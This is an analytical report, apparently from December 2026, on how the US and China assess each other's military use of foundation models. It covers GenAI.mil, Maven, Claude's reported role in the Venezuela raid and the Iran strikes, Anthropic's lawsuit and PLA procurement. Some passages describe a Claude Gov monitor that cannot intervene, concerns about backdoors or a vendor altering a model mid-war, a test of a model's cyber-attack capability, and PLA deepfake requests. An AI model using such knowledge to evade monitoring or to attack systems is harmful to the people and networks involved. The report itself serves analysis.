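# What the United States and China Know About Each Other's Military Use of Foundation Models

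## Foundation models in armed forces and what it takes to assess them

The armed forces of the United States and China both use foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Claude, GPT and Gemini are American examples, and DeepSeek is a Chinese one. Most of the models relevant to this report are large language models (LLMs), which work mainly with text and code. American officials have announced some of their programmes, such as GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI tools, and units of the People's Liberation Army publish some of their requests for bids. Neither country discloses much about what the models do in practice, how well they work or how far commanders rely on them.

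So each government has to estimate how the other uses these models. In the study of war, private information is what one side knows about its own strength or intentions but the other does not. A miscalculation is a decision to arm, threaten, resist or attack based on a wrong estimate of the rival's strength or intentions. Secrecy about military AI creates much private information, which could lead to miscalculation. How much can the United States and China know about each other's use of these models? How could their mistakes lead to an arms race, a misread signal or a war, and what could make such mistakes less likely?

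### How foundation models differ from older military AI

Armed forces used AI long before foundation models, but each system did one job. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes two American cases. In the 1990s, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool helped plan the movement of people and supplies. In 2017, the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which used image-recognition networks to find and classify possible targets in masses of surveillance data. Such a network learns from labelled pictures and can only label pictures, so it cannot, for example, summarise a report about the vehicles it has found.

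In June 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Developers train a transformer on a very large and varied body of text, often with images and audio. The resulting model can summarise, translate, write software and answer questions without a separate system for each task. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) defines foundation models as general-purpose AI that can handle a range of tasks.

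This generality makes the models hard to assess from outside. An analyst who learns that a rival navy has bought a classifier for periscope images knows what it is for and can guess roughly what a good one would change. If the navy has instead bought access to a general language model, it could use the model for anything from processing leave forms faster to ranking targets.

Even specialists blur the distinction between the two kinds of system. Mishra and colleagues mention Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used for targeting, in their account of what foundation models made possible, but Khlaaf and colleagues state that neither is a foundation model. A news report that an army "uses AI for targeting" therefore does not establish which kind the army has. The distinction is also shifting. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe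 that general systems are taking over functions that used to need specialised ones.

### How an armed force adapts a model

A general model's training data includes little or none of an armed force's own material, such as its classified reports, abbreviations and procedures. One remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples to change its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Train the Trainers* (2026), a proposal for mental health support on the battlefield, notes that an armed force can do the fine-tuning offline, so that the model's behaviour stays stable while soldiers use it.

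*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step how a team from two Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems trained a small version of Qwen3 on defence material. Qwen3 is a Chinese open-weight model, which means that its developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can run, test and modify it. The team trained it first on about 107 million tokens, or word fragments, of public American doctrine and government documents, then on 255,000 questions and answers drawn from doctrine and defence news, mixed with general examples, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. Its score on a multiple-choice test of defence knowledge rose from 72% to 79% after the first stage, 85% after the second and 86% after the third. A Qwen model nearly four times as large, without the extra training, scored 78%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 92%. Some of the gain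 probably comes from familiarity with the style of question, because the same automated process produced the training and test questions, though from different passages.

The American company EdgeRunner AI has made the bolder claim that a small model can match a leading one on military tasks. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a small open-weight OpenAI model fine-tuned on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, and compares it with GPT-5 on four military tests at three settings each. The fine-tuned model won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. A tie means only that the test could not detect a difference between the two models. On the 142-question cyber test, for example, the small model's error was 39% higher than GPT-5's at the medium setting, and the result still counted as a tie. Chinese analysts cannot check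 the claim because the company keeps the tests hidden for national security reasons, though American service members and civil servants can ask to audit them.

Connecting a model to documents does not change its parameters. Software searches a library for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In EdgeRunner's product, the user picks a document, asks a question about it and gets an answer with links to the passages it is based on. Sensor data, such as a radar track, can reach a model in much the same way once other software has turned it into text. An armed force can therefore make hourly changes to the material a model uses without retraining the model.

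An agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as a database or a mapping program, and choose each next action based on the last result until the task is finished. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents are better suited than older systems to merging data from many sources, and that developers are already building, testing or selling them for this and for battlefield management.

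### What kinds of work the models can do

Office work is an easy military use for language models. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot what a language model could do for an armed force and tried some of its suggestions. Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well. When they repeated the conversation on another day, it gave a somewhat different list of uses for no apparent reason. They took this as a warning for any military application. Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ended in October 2023, so their doubts about harder work, such as real-time analysis, are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

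Summarizing intelligence takes the same skill, applied to more sensitive material such as intercepted messages, agents' reports and foreign news. Khlaaf and colleagues mention that a contractor, Primer Technologies, advertises a platform that automatically turns open-source material into targeting reports. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes MilChat as a fine-tuned Qwen model that works offline and answers personnel's reference questions about enemy equipment.

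The same paper describes a planning system, COA-GPT. A commander enters the mission as text or an image, and within seconds the system returns several candidate plans, called courses of action. Its developers put military doctrine into the model's input alongside the mission instead of fine-tuning the model.

Target recommendation worries people most. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, the US military's data and targeting platform, uses a language model to help analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets. Decision-support systems like this gather and rank information or propose options for a commander, who still makes the formal decision. Even an intelligence summary comes close to a recommendation, because putting one ship at the top of the page suggests where to look first.

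In cyber operations a model can do much of the work itself. In July 2026, government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, and its builders had included a path for the attacker to find, so the result shows what a model can do to a small and badly protected target.

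### The four layers

Judging a military model requires knowing four things about it. Suppose a fleet headquarters uses a language model every morning to summarize ship movements in a strait.

1. The base model is the general model that the navy started from. It largely determines how well the system can follow a long message, catch a contradiction between two reports and write a clear paragraph.
2. The adaptation is what the navy did to fit the model to military data. Perhaps it fine-tuned the model on ten years of old watch reports and gave it a library of ship types and call signs.
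3. The integration is the model's connection to networks and sensors. Does the summary draw on satellite images from this morning or from last week? Does it still arrive when somebody jams the link?
4. The reliance is the weight that people put on the output. The admiral may skim the summary after the human analysts have finished their briefing, or may send a frigate because of it.

A rival that correctly identified the navy's base model would still not know how good the finished system is, even if the model were open-weight and the rival could download it and test it for weeks. Park and colleagues got a small model to outperform a much larger model from the same family with a modest amount of extra training, so the ranking of base models may change after adaptation. Adaptation can also make a model worse. In the same experiment, the second round of training lowered the model's average score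 on general tests, and the team needed the third round to recover the loss. FitzGerald and colleagues found that some training settings disrupted their model's reasoning.

A spy who stole the fine-tuned model would know more, but would still not know what it was connected to. Even an excellent model will write a fluent but outdated account of where ships are if its data is old. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that in wartime an enemy can destroy the data centre or the network linking it to the user, so they argue for small models that run on a laptop. A mediocre model on a ship's own computer could keep working after a much better one in a data centre was lost on the first day of a war.

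How much a force relies on a model is even harder to see. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior American security officials, many of whom thought adoption mattered most. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that what AI does for an armed force depends less on the technology than on how well the force assimilates it. This is a judgment and not a measurement, but it is plausible. Two fleets could have the same software, but officers in one might have stopped reading its summaries after it put a tanker in the wrong place, while officers in the other now accept them without checking.

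Inferring a model's quality from how a military behaves is no safer. A rival that sees frigates leave port minutes after the morning summary might conclude that the model is very good, when the staff simply trusts it too readily. The rival would miscalculate if it then bought more missiles to offset an advantage that does not exist, or if it made the opposite mistake of deciding that the fleet misses much of what happens around it and tried to send something through the strait undetected.

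### Where the two countries stand in December 2026

The base model is the easiest of the four layers for outsiders to compare. The strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a level that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other tests put the Chinese models further back. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that UK AISI found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks for recent open-weight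 models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap also depends on whether the test questions and answers are public. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt another of its indexes, with more practical agent tasks and with 60% of the weight on private questions or hidden answers. The leader's margin over the best open-weight model then grew from 3 points to 12, as Yang (2026) reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* for the Chinese news site DoNews. None of these comparisons includes the stronger models that American laboratories have built but not released.

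## What US announcements and press reports reveal

The US government publicly names the companies that supply models to its armed forces, so a Chinese analyst can start from a short list of likely base models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the company's two-year agreement was to integrate and improve AI across the whole department. That description is too broad for an analyst to infer any specific military task.

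The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 revealed more about its intentions. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), used it to order officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. A rival should therefore assume that the Pentagon will not accept a supplier's terms that rule out lawful tasks, including targeting. But an analyst cannot tell from the rule which lawful tasks a model performs.

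### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its AI portal for staff, on 9 December 2025 with a pop-up on their computers that read "I want YOU to use AI". At first the portal offered only a government version of Google's Gemini. By early July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 31 August the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorization for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

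Officials talk freely about what people do on the portal, probably because most of it is paperwork. They list planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for ChatGPT, and market research and supply-chain management as uses for Grok. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff can set up ChatGPT to handle repetitive jobs such as filling out travel forms.

The number of users is a poor measure of how much the department relies on the portal. More than half of its roughly 3 million workers have used it, but someone who clicked on the pop-up once in December may count the same as someone who drafts every report with Gemini. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was still giving the figure as 1.7 million when ChatGPT and Grok arrived at the end of August. Either growth had nearly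 stopped over the summer or the press office was reusing an old number.

Officials' accounts are more informative, though they come from only a few people. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports what several officials said about GenAI.mil, on condition of anonymity, at a defence industry conference in September. One had told staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. Another, who pays for Claude at home, reported getting as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. This official complained that GenAI.mil cannot connect to other software, read an inbox or build agents.

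The photograph above the same article shows members of the GenAI.mil task force at Pearl Harbor on 23 July, training sailors to build AI agents. The tools may have reached only some units, or the official may not have known about them. If people with accounts on the portal are unsure what it can do, outsiders who rely on press releases will be even less sure.

### Models on classified networks

The most sensitive work, from weapons testing to communications during operations, happens on classified networks. In early 2026, Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* described Anthropic's Claude as the only system then available on these networks, while OpenAI, Google and xAI were still negotiating. American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security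 customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

This arrangement collapsed in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to accept the "any lawful use" rule and the Pentagon moved to ban its products. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that the Maven Smart System had switched months earlier. He said its users now had newer versions of ChatGPT, which they liked "a lot better than Anthropic", and Grok, which they found faster than both. Michael also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model.

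A Chinese analyst would learn more from these remarks than from all the contract announcements. In them, a senior official confirmed by name that Maven once ran on Anthropic's models and now ran on OpenAI's and xAI's. They also show that the base model in a major targeting system can change within months while the system keeps its name, so an assessment of Maven from March could have been out of date by summer.

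The rest of what Michael said deserves less weight because he was a party to the quarrel with Anthropic and had an incentive to describe the switch as painless. He also gave no test results and did not explain whether the 90% referred to systems, users or queries. The move was not especially quick. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer had told all components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. When that period ended at the start of September, about a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved, although a court order had suspended part of the ban in the meantime.

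### The raid on Caracas

Public information about the US military's use of language models in combat came first from leaks and then from an argument about the leaks. American officials had not planned to reveal any of it.

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The following month the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, the company that builds Maven. The article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, relied on "people familiar with the matter". Axios had two sources of its own, who said the military used Claude during the raid as well as to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did or whether its use involved Palantir. The military had earlier used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence,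 so it is a reasonable guess that Claude did the same for this raid.

The Pentagon declined to comment on the Journal's report, and Palantir did not immediately respond. Anthropic's spokesman would not discuss whether Claude or any other model had been used in a specific operation, but said all users must comply with the company's usage policies.

Then a senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, which the official took as a sign that the company might disapprove. Anthropic denied having discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir beyond routine technical matters. In March Michael made the accusation on the record, saying on a podcast that Anthropic had asked Palantir the question after the raid, according to Fortune (2026). The online magazine Pirate Wires quoted him as calling this an attempt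 to get classified information.

Anthropic's lawsuit produced something close to official confirmation that Claude was used in the Venezuela raid, though what Claude contributed has not been established. In a memorandum of 2 March, which the district court quotes, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "our warfighting systems" during active military operations. In a later declaration, he said he was referring to a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. The court names neither the operation nor the vendor, but Michael's podcast account makes it very likely that the operation was the Venezuela raid and the vendor was Palantir. The court also found it undisputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

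### The strikes on Iran

The United States began bombing Iran early on 28 February, less than half a day after President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Within days, several newspapers reported that the military was using Claude in the war despite the order.

The most detailed report came from the Washington Post. According to The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a Pakistani newspaper's reprint of the report's opening, three people familiar with Maven told the Post that the system was using classified satellite, surveillance and other intelligence data to help with real-time targeting and to help prioritize targets. Two of them said that most parts of the military used Maven with Claude every day. In a passage that Reece (2026) quoted on a blog, two people also told the Post that Maven, "powered by Claude",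 had suggested hundreds of targets while the strikes were being planned, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

The Wall Street Journal reported a different set of uses. It said US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, adds another reported task, evaluating whether the targeting is legal, but attributes it to the military's AI in general, not to Claude.

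Officials confirmed much less. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" without naming any. A Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) included his remark, and five unnamed people said in it that both American and Israeli forces were using Maven. Cooper has also said that AI lets his planners do in seconds what used to take hours or days. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the military insisted humans make the final decisions. The district court found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so the company could hardly have confirmed the details on its own. To learn how the military was using Claude, it would have had to ask the Pentagon or a contractor, and Michael was attacking it for having done that after Caracas.

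The reports also disagree about how much of the work Claude did. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that Claude was an add-on to Maven rather than a necessary part of it. Maven finds potential targets, matches them with weapons and assesses the damage afterwards. Its many components include specialised models that detect objects in satellite images. The parts that combine data and assess damage are older than any large language model. The article cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who describes Claude as helping to coordinate these components rather than recommending targets directly. On this account, Claude was mainly a convenient way for an operator to work with the rest of the system.

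That account is consistent with the Post's report if other components found the candidates and Claude retrieved them and put them in order when an operator asked. It is harder to reconcile with the Journal's report, which lists target identification among Claude's own tasks. Neither Joshi nor the newspapers published evidence, such as a screenshot or a manual, that would show which account is correct. Even if Claude only retrieved and ordered candidates, it would have some influence over where planners look first.

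It helps to see where a model could enter the targeting process, which Joshi breaks down into six steps:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, together with lists of places that forces must not strike, such as schools.
3. A specialist matches the targets with available weapons.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of different strikes.
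5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff write the orders for individual units.

If the newspapers' sources are right, AI helped with at least the second, fourth and fifth steps. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target, but a planner could meet that requirement by spending an hour on each suggestion or by approving fifty in a morning.

A Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed 175 people. Afterwards, a local American news site quoted a Defense Department programmer who said the department had connected a "Claude-based system" to many of its core operational decisions. But the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, as reported by the New York Times and cited by Defense One, points to old data. The school building had once belonged to the military base next door, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently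 missed that it had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Defense One concludes that Maven let planners choose targets faster than they could check them. That may well be true, and it would be a serious failure in how the military integrated and relied on the technology, but it is not evidence about the language model's quality.

### Where the figure of 1,000 targets comes from

Many accounts of the war say that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Claude. The number comes from the military and was not originally connected to AI. On 1 March, Central Command released a list of the weapons and aircraft it had used on the first day. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) used this list and other military statements to report that bombers, fighter jets and other weapons had struck more than 1,000 targets. The command also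 mentioned "special capabilities" that it declined to list, but the article does not mention Claude, Maven or any other AI software.

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the figure at a press conference the next day. According to the Indian newspaper The Sentinel, he credited months, "and in some cases years", of planning against this set of targets.

The Post then linked the number to the software, writing that "in order to strike a blistering 1,000 targets" on the first day, the military had used the most advanced AI it had ever taken to war. Many readers must have taken this to mean that AI found the 1,000 targets, though that is not quite what it means. By 5 March, a press officer wrote in George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) that Claude had "recently helped the U.S. military strike 1000 targets".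 Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine about foreign policy, wrote that the military had used its AI targeting tools, "which still employ Claude", to strike more than 1,000.

The figure of 1,000 targets in 24 hours covers the whole American campaign on its first day. It doesn't show how many targets Maven suggested, what Claude contributed, or how fast a language model works. The only public number for Maven's suggestions is "hundreds", which comes from two unnamed people and refers to the planning before the war. Nobody has published how many of those suggestions American forces struck, or how many were already on a list that human analysts had drawn up. If some of the planning took years, as Caine said, some of the targets were probably on the list before the Pentagon started using Claude Gov in March 2025.

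### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The quarrel began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to the GenAI.mil portal and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on how the military could use the model. Anthropic gave up all but two. It still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and kills targets without a human decision.

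Anthropic's argument about weapons was mostly technical. Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for the task, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

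The Pentagon's argument was about control. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable, but that no vendor would have a veto over the department. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. If this is accurate, it is the government's best point, because no commander wants to have to call a software company during a battle. In his memorandum, Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" with possible backdoors.

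Hegseth gave the company until the afternoon of 27 February. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk, a legal category for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. As the district court noted, the two threats conflict, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump announced the government-wide ban and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

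Because the Pentagon had applied the label under two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it has won in one and lost in the other. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and violated the first of the two laws. By then the Pentagon had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, and based its case on its lack of trust in the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

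On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the case under the second law. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems created a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

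Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

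### What the lawsuit disclosed about use

The California judge had to establish how the Pentagon uses Claude before deciding whether Anthropic could sabotage the model. The resulting account is the most reliable public description of a language model on American military networks, because it rests on sworn declarations that the government did not contest. Most of them came from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it has no control over its models after delivery.

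As of January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon's platforms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. A company probably wouldn't permit offensive hacking by name unless someone had asked for it, but the terms don't show whether anyone has used the platforms for any of these purposes.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. A foreign spy inside Anthropic might therefore learn a great deal about the model but almost nothing about what American officers ask it.

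According to the declarations, once Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The deployed model stays the same until the Pentagon replaces it with a newly trained one. Before each replacement, cloud companies and the Pentagon test the new model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of humans. The Pentagon has therefore measured how well Claude performs on tasks that resemble military work. The results are not public, and they are probably what a rival would most like to see.

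One small clue about adaptation comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. In 2025 it used the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. A rival that tested the commercial version and saw it refuse to discuss a pathogen or a weapon could not conclude that the government's version would also refuse.

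The government remained interested in Anthropic after the ban. In April 2026 the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model with unusual hacking ability, and gave government partners access to it. The court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos at about that time. A rival would have been wrong to conclude from Trump's announcement that Anthropic no longer supplied the US military.

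Sorted by layer, the American evidence looks like this in December 2026:

| Layer | Documented | Reported by unnamed sources | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil. Claude Gov in Pentagon use from March 2025. Maven's move from Anthropic's models to ChatGPT and Grok, according to Michael. | Claude in the Venezuela raid, which Michael's statements largely support, and in the Iran strikes. | Which versions run on classified networks, and how the work is divided among them. |
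| Adaptation | Separate government versions. Looser usage terms for Claude Gov. Pentagon tests before each new Claude model enters service. | Nothing specific. | What military data, if any, went into training. The test results. |
| Integration | GenAI.mil's clearance for sensitive unclassified data. Language models inside Maven. | Claude working in Maven with satellite and surveillance data. No access to inboxes or other software on GenAI.mil, according to one official. | Which parts of Maven a language model can direct, and how current its data is. |
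| Reliance | About 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil. A policy that humans select all targets. Cooper's statement that AI turns hours or days of planning into seconds. | Hundreds of suggested targets before the Iran strikes. Daily use of Claude with Maven across most of the military. | How many suggestions commanders accept, how closely they check them and what they would do without the model. |

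## What Chinese procurement notices, papers and company claims reveal

Most of what outsiders know about the American military's models came from officials, leaks and a lawsuit, and some of it concerns particular operations. Hardly anything of that sort comes out of China. However, units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publish procurement notices, which request bids or announce contract awards. PLA researchers publish papers and apply for patents, and the PLA's suppliers advertise. Outsiders can learn a good deal from these sources about what the PLA wants to buy, but very little about what it uses.

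### How analysts read PLA procurement

The largest public studies of these notices come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They worked in four steps:

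1. They started from a larger collection of procurement documents that the PLA had published to attract Chinese companies.
2. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick out requests that support the development or deployment of AI-enabled or autonomous technology.
3. A language model translated each selected document into English and extracted the details of the project.
4. The authors read a large part of the collection themselves, looking for uses in command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. They checked the translations against the Chinese text.

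Human reviewers could catch notices that the software had wrongly included, but not those it had wrongly excluded.

The figure of 9,000 also depends on a broad definition of AI, which includes virtual-reality platforms, data collection and smart manufacturing as well as language models. The authors do not count requests by technique or military task because they thought such counts would mislead, as some notices are too vague to classify and others combine several techniques. The study therefore cannot show what share of the requests involved language models.

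Even a careful reader of Chinese has to guess at times. The phrase for "target detection" can refer to a weapon's target or to an object in an image. Some notices about space were so short that the authors could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, and they kept the doubtful ones. Requests about the sea were also ambiguous because software that tracks fish can help find submarines. The authors assumed these requests had a military purpose because the buyer was the PLA.

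Other researchers cannot easily check these choices. The notices are no longer online, and the paper does not cite individual documents because they are sensitive, though its authors invite questions about them.

### What the PLA asked for in 2023 and 2024

Decision-support systems appear throughout the requests. Probasco and colleagues attribute this partly to the PLA's low opinion of its own officers, whose weaknesses it hopes to offset with software. One unit wanted a system to predict the course of certain types of events and tabulate when and where they happened. Another wanted to combine several "large foundation models" to process video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. Requests like these led the researchers to warn that AI could complicate signalling in a crisis. Closer to the battlefield, one unit asked for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at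 once over distances of more than 200 miles.

Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. Ships and submarines come up often. PLA units asked for software to combine data from several sensors, track surface ships, recognise submarines by sound and draw three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. They also wanted to learn normal traffic patterns at sea so they could spot anything unusual. The paper links these requests to China's worry about American submarines, which are harder to detect than its own. Much of this technology, such as sonar classification, is older, single-purpose AI and isn't evidence of how the PLA uses language models.

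The requests for deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings) are detailed. One unit wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" with a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. The system had to replace people's faces and heads and generate whole scenes with voices. Another buyer wanted a module for detecting deepfakes and specified four detection models and three sets of test data. Another request was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, so not all of this technology is for use against foreign armed forces.

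Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes procurement notices to reach commercial companies outside its traditional defence industry, which has struggled with the technology needed for "intelligentization", the PLA's term for modernising its forces with AI and related technologies. A company that has never worked for the military can bid only if it knows what the military wants.

Most of the requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The authors interpret these as signs of experiments and prototypes, and they found no requests for major weapons systems. Their interpretation seems right for many of the projects. But the PLA may also not publish its larger purchases, in which case the small budgets partly reflect which contracts it makes public.

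### Who won the contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an earlier CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), covers contract awards from the same two years. They collected 2,857 AI-related award notices, used language models to extract the bidders, winners and prices, and checked a subset by hand. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. The researchers gathered more information about the 338 that had won at least two contracts, using company websites and business registers.

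Eleven of the top fifteen contract winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. But close to three-quarters of the 338 winners were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. Together these vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. The classification relies on companies' own reporting, and the authors expect many of these vendors to have informal or hidden ties to the state.

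The 2,090 awards with a published price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces, so these purchases are either a minor activity or the publicly visible part of a much larger one. The authors lean towards the latter. Their collection contains no classified documents, and they write that it almost certainly underestimates what the PLA buys. They add that winning a public tender can lead to contracts open only to invited companies.

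The PLA published 1,039 of these awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20%, although the study gives 16%. The study is missing a set of contracts from early 2023, so it draws no firm conclusion about the trend. Even a complete series would not show whether the PLA was buying more or only publishing more.

Neither study matches individual requests with awards, so although there were about a third as many awards as requests, the PLA did not necessarily get a third of what it wanted. Requests also describe the technology in more detail, while awards name the winner, so an analyst often knows what a unit wanted without knowing who built it, or the reverse. Award notices show that a supplier won a job, but not whether it delivered, whether the product worked or whether anyone still uses it.

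### Notices that name DeepSeek and other models

Both CSET collections end in December 2024, the month before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous. PLA units started naming the company in procurement documents in February 2025, according to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future.

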